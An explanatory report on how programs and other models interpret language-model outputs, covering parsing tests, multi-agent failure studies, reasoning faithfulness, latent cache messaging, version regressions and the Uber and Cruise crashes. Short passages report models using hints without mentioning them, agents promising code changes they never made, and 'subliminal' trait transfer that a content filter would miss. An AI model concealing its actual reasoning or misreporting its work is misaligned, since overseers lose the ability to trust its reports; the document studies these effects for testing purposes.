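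Later work looks more closely at the code. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) defines nine faulty coding practices at the points where programs call language models and measures how common they are in 692 projects. Shao and colleagues counted broader symptoms, so their figures are not directly comparable with these. *LIDL* (2026) presents a method meant to locate the code responsible for such defects and evaluates it on 146 of them.

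### A test that needs no access to the model

A developer can test how a program reads a model's answers by supplying the answers by hand:

1. Choose an answer and decide what the program should do with it.
2. Write the answer in several ways, varying the wording, order, units and markup but keeping the content fixed.
3. Give each version to the program in place of the model's output.
4. Count how often the program's action changes.

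The table applies this to the garage's booking program, which expects the whole reply to be JSON.

| Version of the answer | What varies | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| `{"duration": 180, "unit": "minutes"}` | Nothing | Reserves 180 minutes |
| `{"unit": "minutes", "duration": 180}` | Order | Reserves 180 minutes |
| `{"duration": 3, "unit": "hours"}` | Units | Reserves 3 minutes |
| The first record, inside Markdown code marks | Markup | Makes no booking |
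| The repair will take three hours. | Wording | Makes no booking |

The action changes in three of the four variations. Constrained decoding would stop the model from adding code marks or replying with a sentence, but the model could still answer in hours if the schema allowed that unit. An answer in hours leads to a wrong booking without an error message. The developer can fix this by having the program convert hours to minutes.

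A program can pass this test without reading the answer. Verlan, which reports an animal whenever the service recognises any object, would do the same thing for every version. The tester therefore also needs answers with different content, such as a 90-minute repair, to check that the program's action changes when it should.

The three-in-four result is not an estimate of how often the program will fail in use, because the model may write some of these versions often and others never. A tester who can call the model can collect a sample of its replies and weight each version by how often it appears, though a model update may change those frequencies.

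The test also covers only the versions that someone thinks to write. Xu and colleagues faced the same problem when creating training examples for TinyV. They had a language model rewrite correct answers with different formatting, numerical approximations or equivalent expressions, and then had language models check that the new versions were still correct. But whether two versions have the same content can depend on the program that reads them. "About three hours" may be as good as 180 minutes for a program that books garage appointments, but not for one that calculates a mechanic's pay.

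## Do language models read one another's messages correctly?

If the garage replaced its booking program with a second language model, most of the failures in that test would probably disappear, because the second model could convert "three hours" to minutes and ignore the code marks around a record. But its reading would be harder to check, because it might use the unit in one booking and ignore it in the next, and a developer couldn't trace the difference to a line of code. A fixed rule that ignores the unit does so every time, and a developer can find the line responsible.

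### What the failure counts include

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues counted failures among language-model agents in 1,642 traces (records of what the agents wrote and did) from seven frameworks running older models. They defined 14 types of failure in three groups: faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results.

To test the definitions, they measured agreement between labellers with Cohen's kappa:

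kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Human experts reached 0.88, but on only 15 traces and after rounds of discussion about the definitions. OpenAI's o1 model reached 0.77 against human labels and then labelled the full set.

Misalignment between agents made up about 32% of the labelled failures. *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark built from these failures, describes the group as cases where agents do not correctly track, interpret or respond to one another's roles, knowledge or intentions. Most of the failures in this group are not misreadings, so the 32% figure overstates the share that misreading accounts for.

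| Type of misalignment | Share of labelled failures | What happened to the message |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's action does not match its own reasoning | 13.2% | Another agent's message need not be involved |
| An agent ignores another's input | 1.9% | It arrived but had no apparent effect |
| An agent withholds information | 0.85% | It never arrived |
| Conversation resets, failures to ask for clarification, and drifting off the task | 16.4% | Unclear |

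Only the 1.9% directly concerns what a receiver did with a message. Misreadings may also have caused some of the other failures, including those in the other two groups, so the total share of failures caused by misreading is unknown. For example, an agent checking another agent's work may approve it because it misunderstood that agent's report.

Later work has the same difficulty. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 debates in which open-weight models discussed a question over several rounds and ended with a wrong answer. They found failures of recovery or correction in 94.9% of these debates. That figure is high almost by definition, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has not recovered from its mistakes.

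The comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of each group, but agents kept a wrong framing of the question in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones, and agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. When an agent disregards a correction, the labels do not show whether it misread the correction or understood it and wrongly rejected it. Lack of evidence also explains many failures. On two sets of questions, letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, whereas enlarging the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

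*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested stronger models on 652 programming tasks. Two agents each had to add a feature to the same software, and the features were compatible but often required changes to the same code. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent building both features. Allowing messages reduced conflicts between their changes but did not raise the success rate.

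*AECP* (2026), which proposes a different way for coding agents to communicate, summarises the causes of failure that Khatua and colleagues identified. In some cases, an agent received its partner's plan but did not allow for it in its own code. In others, an agent promised a change and never made it, while its partner wrote code that assumed the change was there. The partner understood the promise correctly but relied on it without checking that the change had been made. In a third group, the agents never exchanged the information they needed.

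### When the message does not contain enough

A receiver can read a message correctly and still lack the information it needs. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of a customer who ordered one of two types of connector. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent reports a 50% chance that the delivery matches the order. Both reports are perfectly calibrated, but a third agent can't work out from them whether the right connector arrived. It could if the two agents sent the connector types instead.

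In an experiment with 60 orders of this kind, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer for 44. When the system passed on the underlying specifications instead, a language model got all 60 right. The two Qwen models in the study had reported exactly correct probabilities, so for them the errors came entirely from sending probabilities rather than specifications.

Chu and Shen separate this problem from two others: the sender may choose the wrong facts, and the receiver may misuse the right ones. Their lookup task can show both of these other problems. One agent has an error code, and the other has a manual that gives a yes-or-no decision for every code. When Gemma-4-E4B, a small model, played both parts, the agent with the code failed to send it in 32 of 50 exchanges, but the system still answered 35 correctly. Guessing explains most of that, since getting all 18 exchanges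 with the code right and guessing half of the other 32 correctly would make 34.

The clearest misreading occurred when the second agent sent its whole manual of 1,024 decisions in a compressed code. Qwen3.5-27B received everything it needed but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. With a reasoning limit eight times as large, it answered all 25 correctly. Three errors are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a model can misread a complete message, and that a limit on reasoning can be the cause.

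### Testing whether a receiver uses a message

Guessing can produce correct answers, so a tester needs a way to detect whether a message had any effect. Researchers faced this problem before language models were common, when they trained simple agents to invent their own signals. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where a message depends on what the sender observes or does, from positive listening, where the message changes the receiver's behaviour.

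An agent's messages can predict its own actions without influencing the agent that receives them. In one experiment, two agents played a game with payoffs that changed every round, and each sent a symbol before acting. The symbols predicted the sender's next action, so the agents appeared to be announcing their moves. But changing the symbol had almost no effect on the other agent in 89% of rounds in the smallest version of the game and 99.9% in the largest.

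The researchers then repeated the training with every symbol replaced by a random one before it reached the other agent. The senders' original symbols still predicted the senders' own actions just as well, although the other agent could not have been using them. This happened because each sender's network used the same inner layers to choose the action and the symbol. When separate networks made the two choices, the link between symbols and actions nearly disappeared.

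To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues propose the causal influence of communication. A tester holds everything else the receiver sees fixed, changes the message and records the action. For one situation, the measure is

influence = Σₘ Σₐ p(m) × p(a | m) × log₂ [p(a | m) / p(a)],

where p(m) is how often message m is sent, p(a | m) is how often the receiver takes action a after that message, and p(a) is how often it takes that action overall. The tester then averages over many situations. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. It is 0 if the message makes no difference. (The paper's own figures use natural logarithms and have a higher floor, equal to the logarithm of the number of possible messages.)

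Suppose one agent checks software releases and sends "ready" or "faulty" to a second agent, which decides whether to publish them. The checks are always right, and 90% of releases are ready. In the test, the first agent instead sends "ready" 90% of the time and "faulty" 10% of the time, regardless of the release's state. The table compares four receivers.

| Receiver | Publishes after "ready" | Publishes after "faulty" | Correct decisions in normal use | Influence |
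|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything | 100% | 100% | 90% | 0 bits |
| Sometimes heeds a warning | 100% | 50% | 95% | 0.19 bits |
| Follows the message | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.47 bits |
| Reverses the message | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.47 bits |

The first receiver is right 90% of the time, but it acts the same whatever the message contains. Each p(a | m) therefore equals p(a), and because the logarithm of 1 is 0, the influence is 0. For the receiver that follows the message, the influence is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.47.

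The messages influence the last receiver just as much, although it misreads every one. The 2020 survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* describes high causal influence as necessary and sufficient for positive listening. But correct interpretation takes more than listening, so the tester also has to decide in advance what the receiver should do after each message, as in the garage test, and compare that with what it does.

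Low influence is not always a fault either, because a receiver may reasonably give little weight to a message that repeats what it knows. In the game, each agent already knew from the payoffs most of what it could learn from the other's symbol.

To test whether a receiver uses a message, changing the message works better than reading ordinary logs. If the publishing agent also reads the test results, its decisions will match the checker's messages even if it ignores them. Logs can also make a receiver appear to ignore messages it uses, because when the best response to a message depends on the situation, the responses can cancel out on average.

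Deleting the message is also risky, because neural networks can behave oddly when an expected input is missing. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) therefore adds a placebo. Before an agent acts, it receives the original message, no message, or a placebo, which is a neutral message in the same format. In teams of four agents, the original message raised the rate of policy violations by 16.4 percentage points compared with the placebo and by 20.3 compared with no message. The 3.9-point difference is the effect of receiving any message at all. The tasks were artificial and involved a single action, and the agent could have completed them within the rules without help. The messages clearly influenced the agents, which would have done better on these tasks if they had given the messages less weight.

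*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) uses seven versions of the message, including unrelated text and the receiver's own words attributed to its partner. Comparing these can show whether a receiver responds to the content or to the supposed sender.

### Can a receiver trust the reasons a model gives?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and another model may use that reasoning to decide whether to accept the answer. The reasoning is called faithful if it describes the process that produced the answer. If it is unfaithful, the second model can understand every sentence and still be wrong about why the first model gave that answer.

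Researchers can test this by changing the reasoning, much as Lowe and colleagues changed the messages. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments from 2023 that cut a model's reasoning short or inserted errors into it. The models often still reached the correct answer, which suggests the answer did not depend on every written step.

Another test puts a hint in the question and checks whether the model mentions it. Anthropic ran such a test in 2025 and found that reasoning models often used a hint without mentioning it. Whether a model mentions a hint can depend heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

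Suppose half of the puzzles contain a hint and the model never mentions one that isn't there. When the model doesn't mention a hint, the chance that the puzzle contained one falls from 50% to about 5% if the hints are harmful, but only to about 49% if they are helpful. A receiving model could therefore treat the lack of a mention as good evidence that there was no hint only if the hints are harmful.

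The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?", with a plausible argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not completely so.

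How much this matters depends on what the receiver uses the reasoning for. If the sender gives a mathematical proof, the receiver can check each step, and the proof's validity doesn't depend on how the sender found it. But if a model that screens loan applications writes that it ignored the applicant's address, the receiver cannot confirm this from the text. It would have to change the address and see whether the decision changes.

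### Messages without words

Some newer systems let models exchange internal states instead of text. As a language model processes text, it stores two sets of numbers for each token at each layer, called keys and values, in a key-value cache. The keys determine how much weight the token gets when the model processes later text, and the values determine what the token contributes.

Normally, the sender turns its internal state into words, and the receiver builds its own cache by reading them. LatentMAS, one of the systems described in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026), instead passes the sender's cache directly to the receiver, which continues from it. The sender can also "think" without words by feeding its final internal state back in as its next input. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) connects different models through a trained module that converts the sender's cache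 and merges it with the receiver's. It reports consistently better results and efficiency than when the models communicate in text.

The usual argument for this approach is that a model writing text picks one token at each step and discards the probabilities it gave to all the others. However, a better score does not show that the receiver used the extra information. Zhang and Emu tested whether it did by replacing LatentMAS messages with ones about a different problem from the same test. The table shows the effects on accuracy, in percentage points, for school-level problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH-500).

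| Receiver and test | Real message, compared with none | Message about another problem, compared with none | Real message, compared with one about another problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |

In the first row, the messages seem to make no difference because two effects nearly cancel out. Receiving a message made the smaller model perform worse, but the relevant content offset most of that loss. In the third row, more than half of the 15-point gain remained when the message was about the wrong problem, so that part of the gain can't come from information about the problem at hand.

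The samples were small, with 60 competition problems for the smaller model and 40 for the larger one, each run once. The last figure in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. The baseline in each comparison was no message, so the results do not show whether caches work better than text. On the school-level problems, the smaller model did about as well with a message it had written itself as with one from the other agent.

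Some tests become impossible when models pass caches, but a tester can still swap whole messages, as Zhang and Emu did, and measure their influence. A tester can also train a separate program to predict a chosen fact from the cache, such as whether the sender's answer was right. As with the network that recognised hospitals from X-rays, accurate predictions would show only that the information is present, not that the receiver uses it.

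*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a task that the receiver can't solve alone. One agent knows which of ten slots to look up and the other has the codes, so they need to pass information in both directions to get the correct answer. The task can show that a message carried the code, but only because the researchers know exactly what the message had to contain.

The garage test can't be used when models send each other caches, because nobody can write a cache by hand that means "three hours", let alone several versions with the same meaning. A schema can check the size and type of the numbers in a cache but not what they stand for. When the final answer is wrong, an investigator can't read the cache to find out whether the sender got the facts wrong or the receiver misread the message.

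Even a readable message can have effects that its content doesn't explain. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. When they trained a "student" model on those numbers, which contained no references to cats, the student sometimes became obsessed with cats too. They called this subliminal learning. The effect appeared mainly when both models shared a base model.

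This happened through training, so it does not show that a model can pick up a trait by reading numbers in a message. But a system that trains on another model's outputs is also a receiving system, and a filter searching those outputs for mentions of cats would have found nothing. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a low-compute form of training that adjusts a small set of added weights. It analyzes open-weight models because OpenAI, whose models showed the effect reliably, does not disclose how its training service works.

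## Does a program that reads one version of a model correctly still read the next?

Tests of how a program reads a model's outputs apply only to the version of the model used in the tests. If the supplier replaces that version and the program stays the same, the whole system can get worse even if the new version is more accurate.

### How a better model can make a system worse

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 invoices, and an update raises its accuracy from 90% to 92%. The new version fixes 50 of the old version's 100 errors but missorts 30 invoices that the old version sorted correctly. These 30 new errors are called negative flips, and the negative flip rate is 30 / 1,000 = 3%.

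Suppose also that the receiving program has rules for catching the old errors. For example, it holds blurred scans for a second check because the old version often failed on them. These rules catch 90% of the old errors but none of the new ones, which occur on invoices that the old version handled well.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 900 | 920 |
| Errors the rules catch | 90 | 45 |
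| Errors that get through | 10 | 35 |

The model makes 20 fewer errors, but 25 more get through. The 30 new mistakes are model errors. The program also misreads them, because it gives them a degree of trust that only the old version had earned. (A second model trained on the old outputs can fail in a similar way, through entanglement.)

In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) simulated such a failure in a system that looks for fraudulent receipts. A model reads the characters on a receipt, and a program compares the company's name with a list of known fakes, such as "Nlke" with a lower-case L. The researchers retrained the model on five times as much data, but with 25% label noise between look-alike characters such as "i" and "l". Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, while accuracy on the lower-case L fell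 from 77% to 17%. They estimated that the chance of misreading "Nlke", and so missing the fraud, rose from 55% to 86%. Accuracy on the capital Z also fell, from 79% to 21%, although they had added no noise to its labels.

Negative flips can occur without any change in the data. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image networks with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If those differences favour each network equally, replacing one with the other causes negative flips on 5.2% of the images, with no gain in accuracy.

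### How hosted models have changed

Customers of a hosted model may not know that it has changed. Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019), in *Losing Confidence in Quality*, repeatedly sent the same images to services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft over 11 months. On one service, the top label changed for 16% of images in a set of 1,650 and 6% in a set of 5,000. Two services changed the capitalisation of their labels. A person would hardly notice, but a program that looks for an exact match with "fire" would miss "Fire".

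The confidence scores in that study changed so little that the researchers attributed the differences to noise. Cummaudo later wrote in an article for Deakin University that the tests showed "many cases of substantial confidence change", which the original figures do not support.

*HAPI*, by Chen, Jin and colleagues, provides better evidence of changing confidence. It collects 1,761,417 outputs from commercial services between 2020 and 2022. Performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset. On one set of spoken digits, the accuracy of Microsoft's service fell slightly between 2020 and 2021, but its average confidence rose by 31.7 points on the recordings it answered the same way in both years. A program that sent low-confidence answers to a person would have sent fewer in 2021, even though the service was making more mistakes.

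On the same recordings, the accuracy of IBM's service rose from 74.7% to 78.0%, but 20.6% of its answers changed. Corrections outnumbered new errors by 3.3 percentage points, so the negative flip rate was at most (20.6 − 3.3) / 2, or about 8.7%. The rate was lower if some of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another.

### Does a change of format count?

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave 50 easy programming problems to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, with an instruction to return only code. They sent each answer unedited to an online judge, which ran and tested it. The June versions often put the code inside Markdown code marks, so it could not run as delivered. The table shows the share of answers that passed before and after the researchers removed the extra text.

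| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| GPT-4, extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, as delivered | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5, extra text removed | 46% | 48% |

The fall from 52% to 10% reflects a change in the format of GPT-4's output, not in its ability to write code. Its score rose when the extra text was removed, though with only 50 problems, some of that rise could be due to chance.

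For a receiving program, however, the format determines whether it can use the code at all. After the update, a program that ran the answers as delivered would have dropped from 26 successes to 5, while one that first removed the marks would have risen from 26 to 35. Developers could not have predicted which of these results their program would get from any measure of the model's ability.

Even a single capital letter can have this effect. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to answer "yes or no" in square brackets, the March version followed the instruction 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%. The June version still used the brackets but capitalized the first letter of the answer.

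An update can also help a program read a model's output correctly. A question-answering program built with the LangChain software gave the exact reference answer 1.2% of the time with GPT-4's March version and 37.8% of the time with the June version. In one case, the March version had found the right answer, but the program could not parse it because the model had not followed the required format.

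*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) reports that the latest update in one model series lowered instruction-following scores by 3.9 percentage points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points under looser marking. A program that reads the model's output by rigid rules would be closer to the strict marker.

### Flips between recent language models

Model updates usually bring both gains and losses. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* tested nine combinations of update and benchmark and found reliable improvements and reliable regressions in each.

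*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured flips in language models' judgements of whether a document is relevant to a search. Qwen 3.0 got wrong 22.6% of the judgements that Qwen 2.5 had got right. This rate leaves out cases that the older model got wrong, so it is higher than the negative flip rate defined above. In the invoice example, the equivalent figure would be 30 / 900, or 3.3%.

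The rates also depended on the prompt, and going back to an older version could be worse than upgrading. With one prompt, upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, while moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's. So a team that has adapted its program to a new version cannot assume it can safely return to the old one.

A model update is more likely to break requirements that the developer never wrote down. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) measured how often answers from different versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 met particular requirements, such as being easy to skim. Performance got worse in 22.9% of cases. Drops of more than 20% were almost twice as common when the prompt did not state the requirement. Between its May and August versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce skimmable answers when the prompt didn't ask for them. A developer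 can reduce this risk by stating in the prompt whatever the receiving program depends on, including units and capitalisation.

It would help if a program could recognise which answers an update had made worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested signals available when the model answers and found none that worked in every setting. A developer therefore needs to compare the versions on real cases.

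### Training new versions to keep old successes

Two scores measure how well an update preserves what a receiving system relies on. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) proposed the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the invoice example, this is 870 / 900, or 96.7%. Srivastava and colleagues added the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made, which is 50 / 80, or 62.5%. From this second score, the invoice program's developer would learn that more than a third of the new version's errors are ones the program's rules were not built for.

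Bansal and colleagues studied people who used a simulated AI adviser. When an update raised the adviser's accuracy from 80% to 85% but introduced new kinds of error, the person and adviser performed worse together. In separate tests of hospital death predictions, a more accurate model was right on only 40% of the cases its predecessor had got right, although the predecessor was trained on just 200 examples. The researchers suggest training new versions with an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right. They found that a modest penalty improved compatibility with little loss of performance.

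Yan and colleagues' method, focal distillation, also draws on the old version's outputs. It adds this penalty for each training example:

(α + β × c) × distance between the old and new outputs,

where c is 1 if the old version was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α and β set the strength of the penalty. The new version therefore has most reason to imitate the old one where the old one was right. For two networks of the same design, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of many networks reduced flips further, to 1.70%, but required about 16 times as many parameters.

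In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to language models by training a small set of added weights for the new model on a particular task. Training pulls the model being trained towards the new model's output when it predicts the next token correctly, and towards the old model's output when it doesn't.

On one multiple-choice test, updating Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy by only 0.17 points, yet 10.27% of answers went from right to wrong (negative flips). MUSCLE cut that rate by about 40%, to 6.10%. It also raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%, so some of the flips disappeared because the model made fewer mistakes. But total errors fell by only 24%, which suggests that the method also made the remaining errors more likely to be on questions the old model had missed too. The benefit was small when the new model was already much better than the old one, and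 in one such case the flip rate rose slightly.

These methods require access to the models' training, so a customer of a closed service cannot use them but can test an update before accepting it.

### A regression test for a hosted model

A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. For a program that calls a hosted model, it could run as follows:

1. Draw a fixed set of cases at random from those the system meets in use, and write down the correct action for each. Keep a separate list of critical cases, such as the fake names on a fraud list.
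2. Run the old version five times on each case with the receiving program attached, and record what the program does.
3. Do the same with the new version.
4. Count a flip if the program acted correctly in at least four of the five runs with the old version and in at most one with the new version.
5. Reject the update if the number of flips reaches a limit chosen before the test, or if any critical case flips.

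The test compares the program's actions because the model's accuracy can stay the same when the program fails. If the new version starts giving the garage's booking program durations in hours instead of minutes, its answers are just as accurate, but the bookings are wrong. A change in wording counts as a flip only if it affects the booking.

Repeated runs are necessary because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. When Chen and colleagues gave the March version of GPT-3.5 an opinion survey twice, 2.8% of its answers differed between runs, compared with 7.0% for the June version. Random variation of that size could easily hide a 3% flip rate or be mistaken for one.

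Suppose the program acts correctly 90% of the time on a particular case with either version. Comparing one run of each would show a false flip 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1), while the five-run rule would show one about 0.04% of the time. Single runs can also miss real changes. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* cites an experiment on open-weight models in which single runs missed 42% of the cases that had reliably changed. The five-run rule would also usually miss a case where the program's accuracy fell to 50%, and detecting such partial losses takes more runs.

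The number of test cases needed depends on what the tester wants to know. If the true flip rate is 3%, 99 random cases give about a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip. But one flip among 99 cases doesn't show that the rate is as high as 3%.

Suppose a team will tolerate a rate of 1% but wants to reject an update with a rate of 3%. With 262 cases and a limit of six flips, it would wrongly reject an update at 1% about 5% of the time and correctly reject one at 3% about 80% of the time. With 500 cases and a limit of ten, those figures become about 3% and 93%. To estimate a 3% rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, the team would need

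1.96² × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.01² ≈ 1,118 cases.

The 262-case test takes 2,620 calls to the models, because it runs each version five times per case.

A flip is not always a good reason to reject an update. Srivastava and colleagues point out that a test set may contain cases that rarely arise in use, and that greater accuracy can be worth some incompatibility. Counting flips also treats every failure as equally serious. When some failures do far more harm than others, as with the fire alarm, the developer should also compare the total harm from the program's actions under each version.

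If an update causes failures, the developer can sometimes repair the program or the prompt. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio runs a set of tests on the new model, rewrites the prompts that fail and repeats until all the tests pass, then checks its current workload. Tursio's first move to a new model took a couple of months, and this procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks.

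### What pinning a version allows

The test above requires the old version to remain available. In 2019, Cummaudo and colleagues asked suppliers to let customers request a model as it stood on a particular date. Some suppliers now offer fixed versions, such as OpenAI's dated versions of GPT-4o, and a developer can "pin" one by naming it in every call. Anthropic says it does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, as *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) notes.

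An unpinned model name gives less protection because the provider can redirect it to an updated version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT-5 under such a name, in which the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between measurements two months apart.

Pinning a model does not hold constant everything that affects its output. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes "product drift", in which the provider replaces or removes the model, from "version drift", in which the model stays the same but the provider changes its safety filters, default settings or infrastructure. Pinning mainly protects against replacement. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* reports that a pinned Claude model's behaviour still changed. In June, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of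 runs. Under a later setting that partly recovered its earlier behaviour, it reasoned first in every run.

Open weights do not guarantee stability either if another company runs the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 services hourly for more than four months by requesting a single token and recording the probabilities behind it. It identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of which affected open-weight models. Such monitoring costs about 14 cents a year per service, according to the paper. It cannot show whether a change affects a particular program, but a developer can use it to decide when to repeat the regression test. The developer should also repeat the test after changing the prompt or the documents that the model searches, since *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists both as sources of instability.

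As of late 2026, a customer can keep using a pinned version of a hosted model while testing its successor, but only until the supplier chooses to retire the old version. The supplier may then redirect calls to another model, whose output the program may parse but misread, without the error that would alert the developer if the call failed. Customers need enough notice to test, make repairs and test again, which at Tursio's pace takes at least a couple of weeks. Before the old version is retired, the developer should save its outputs and the program's actions on the fixed cases, because nobody outside the supplier can reproduce them afterwards.

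## How can a model and the system that uses it be tested together?

A regression test treats each case separately, which suits invoices and garage bookings. Self-driving cars are harder to test because their driving software depends on a series of reports. The perception software reports the objects around the car many times a second, and the driving software combines those reports over time to work out where each object is going. The combined result can be wrong even when most of the reports are good enough, as a fatal crash in 2018 showed.

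### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, and tracked her until the collision, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

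The system used an object's class and earlier positions to predict where the object would go. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to follow the lane, and treated an object classed as "other" as standing still. The system ignored an object's earlier positions whenever its class changed.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
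| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Standing still after each change, otherwise along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
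| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency but holds back for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. The system also would not brake hard just to soften a collision it could not avoid. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and began to steer only 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact.

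The class was wrong throughout, which is an error in the perception output, but the positions were good enough to predict the collision. When the system first detected the woman, she was about 10 feet from the median kerb. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the lane next to the car's, about 20 feet from the kerb, so she was moving at nearly 6 feet per second. A straight line at that speed would have put her about 42 feet from the kerb at the time of impact, and the car's lane ran from about 33 to 47 feet. The car was still 243 feet away. Under the limits Uber had set on automatic braking, it could have stopped in about 140 feet. (These are rough calculations from NTSB's measurements.)

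The path prediction therefore misinterpreted the perception output. A change from "vehicle" to "bicycle" meant that the object's classification was uncertain, but the prediction treated the object as a new one with no history. The one-second delay was a separate problem of reliance, because the system gave too little weight to a correct warning.

After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and gradually removed the delay. When the company simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the car braked more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the woman. The new software also classified her correctly, so the simulation does not show how much keeping the earlier positions helped.

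NTSB describes the perception software without saying whether a trained model assigned the classes. In its analysis, it mentions machine learning only in a general remark about developing automated driving.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). Cruise commissioned an investigation and published the results. Koopman (2024) describes a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The investigation was not fully independent, because Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM (Smith, 2024).

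Exponent found that the Cruise car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Carrier Management (2024) reports that the car lost track of the pedestrian after the impact because most of her body was out of view of its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. One wheel ran over her before the car stopped.

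The Cruise robotaxi classified its frontal impact with a pedestrian as a side impact. Instead of staying where it was, it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, a location error also kept the car from detecting that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. Cruise later recalled its software. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) quotes the company as saying in the recall that its collision detection subsystem could make a car pull over when it should remain stationary.

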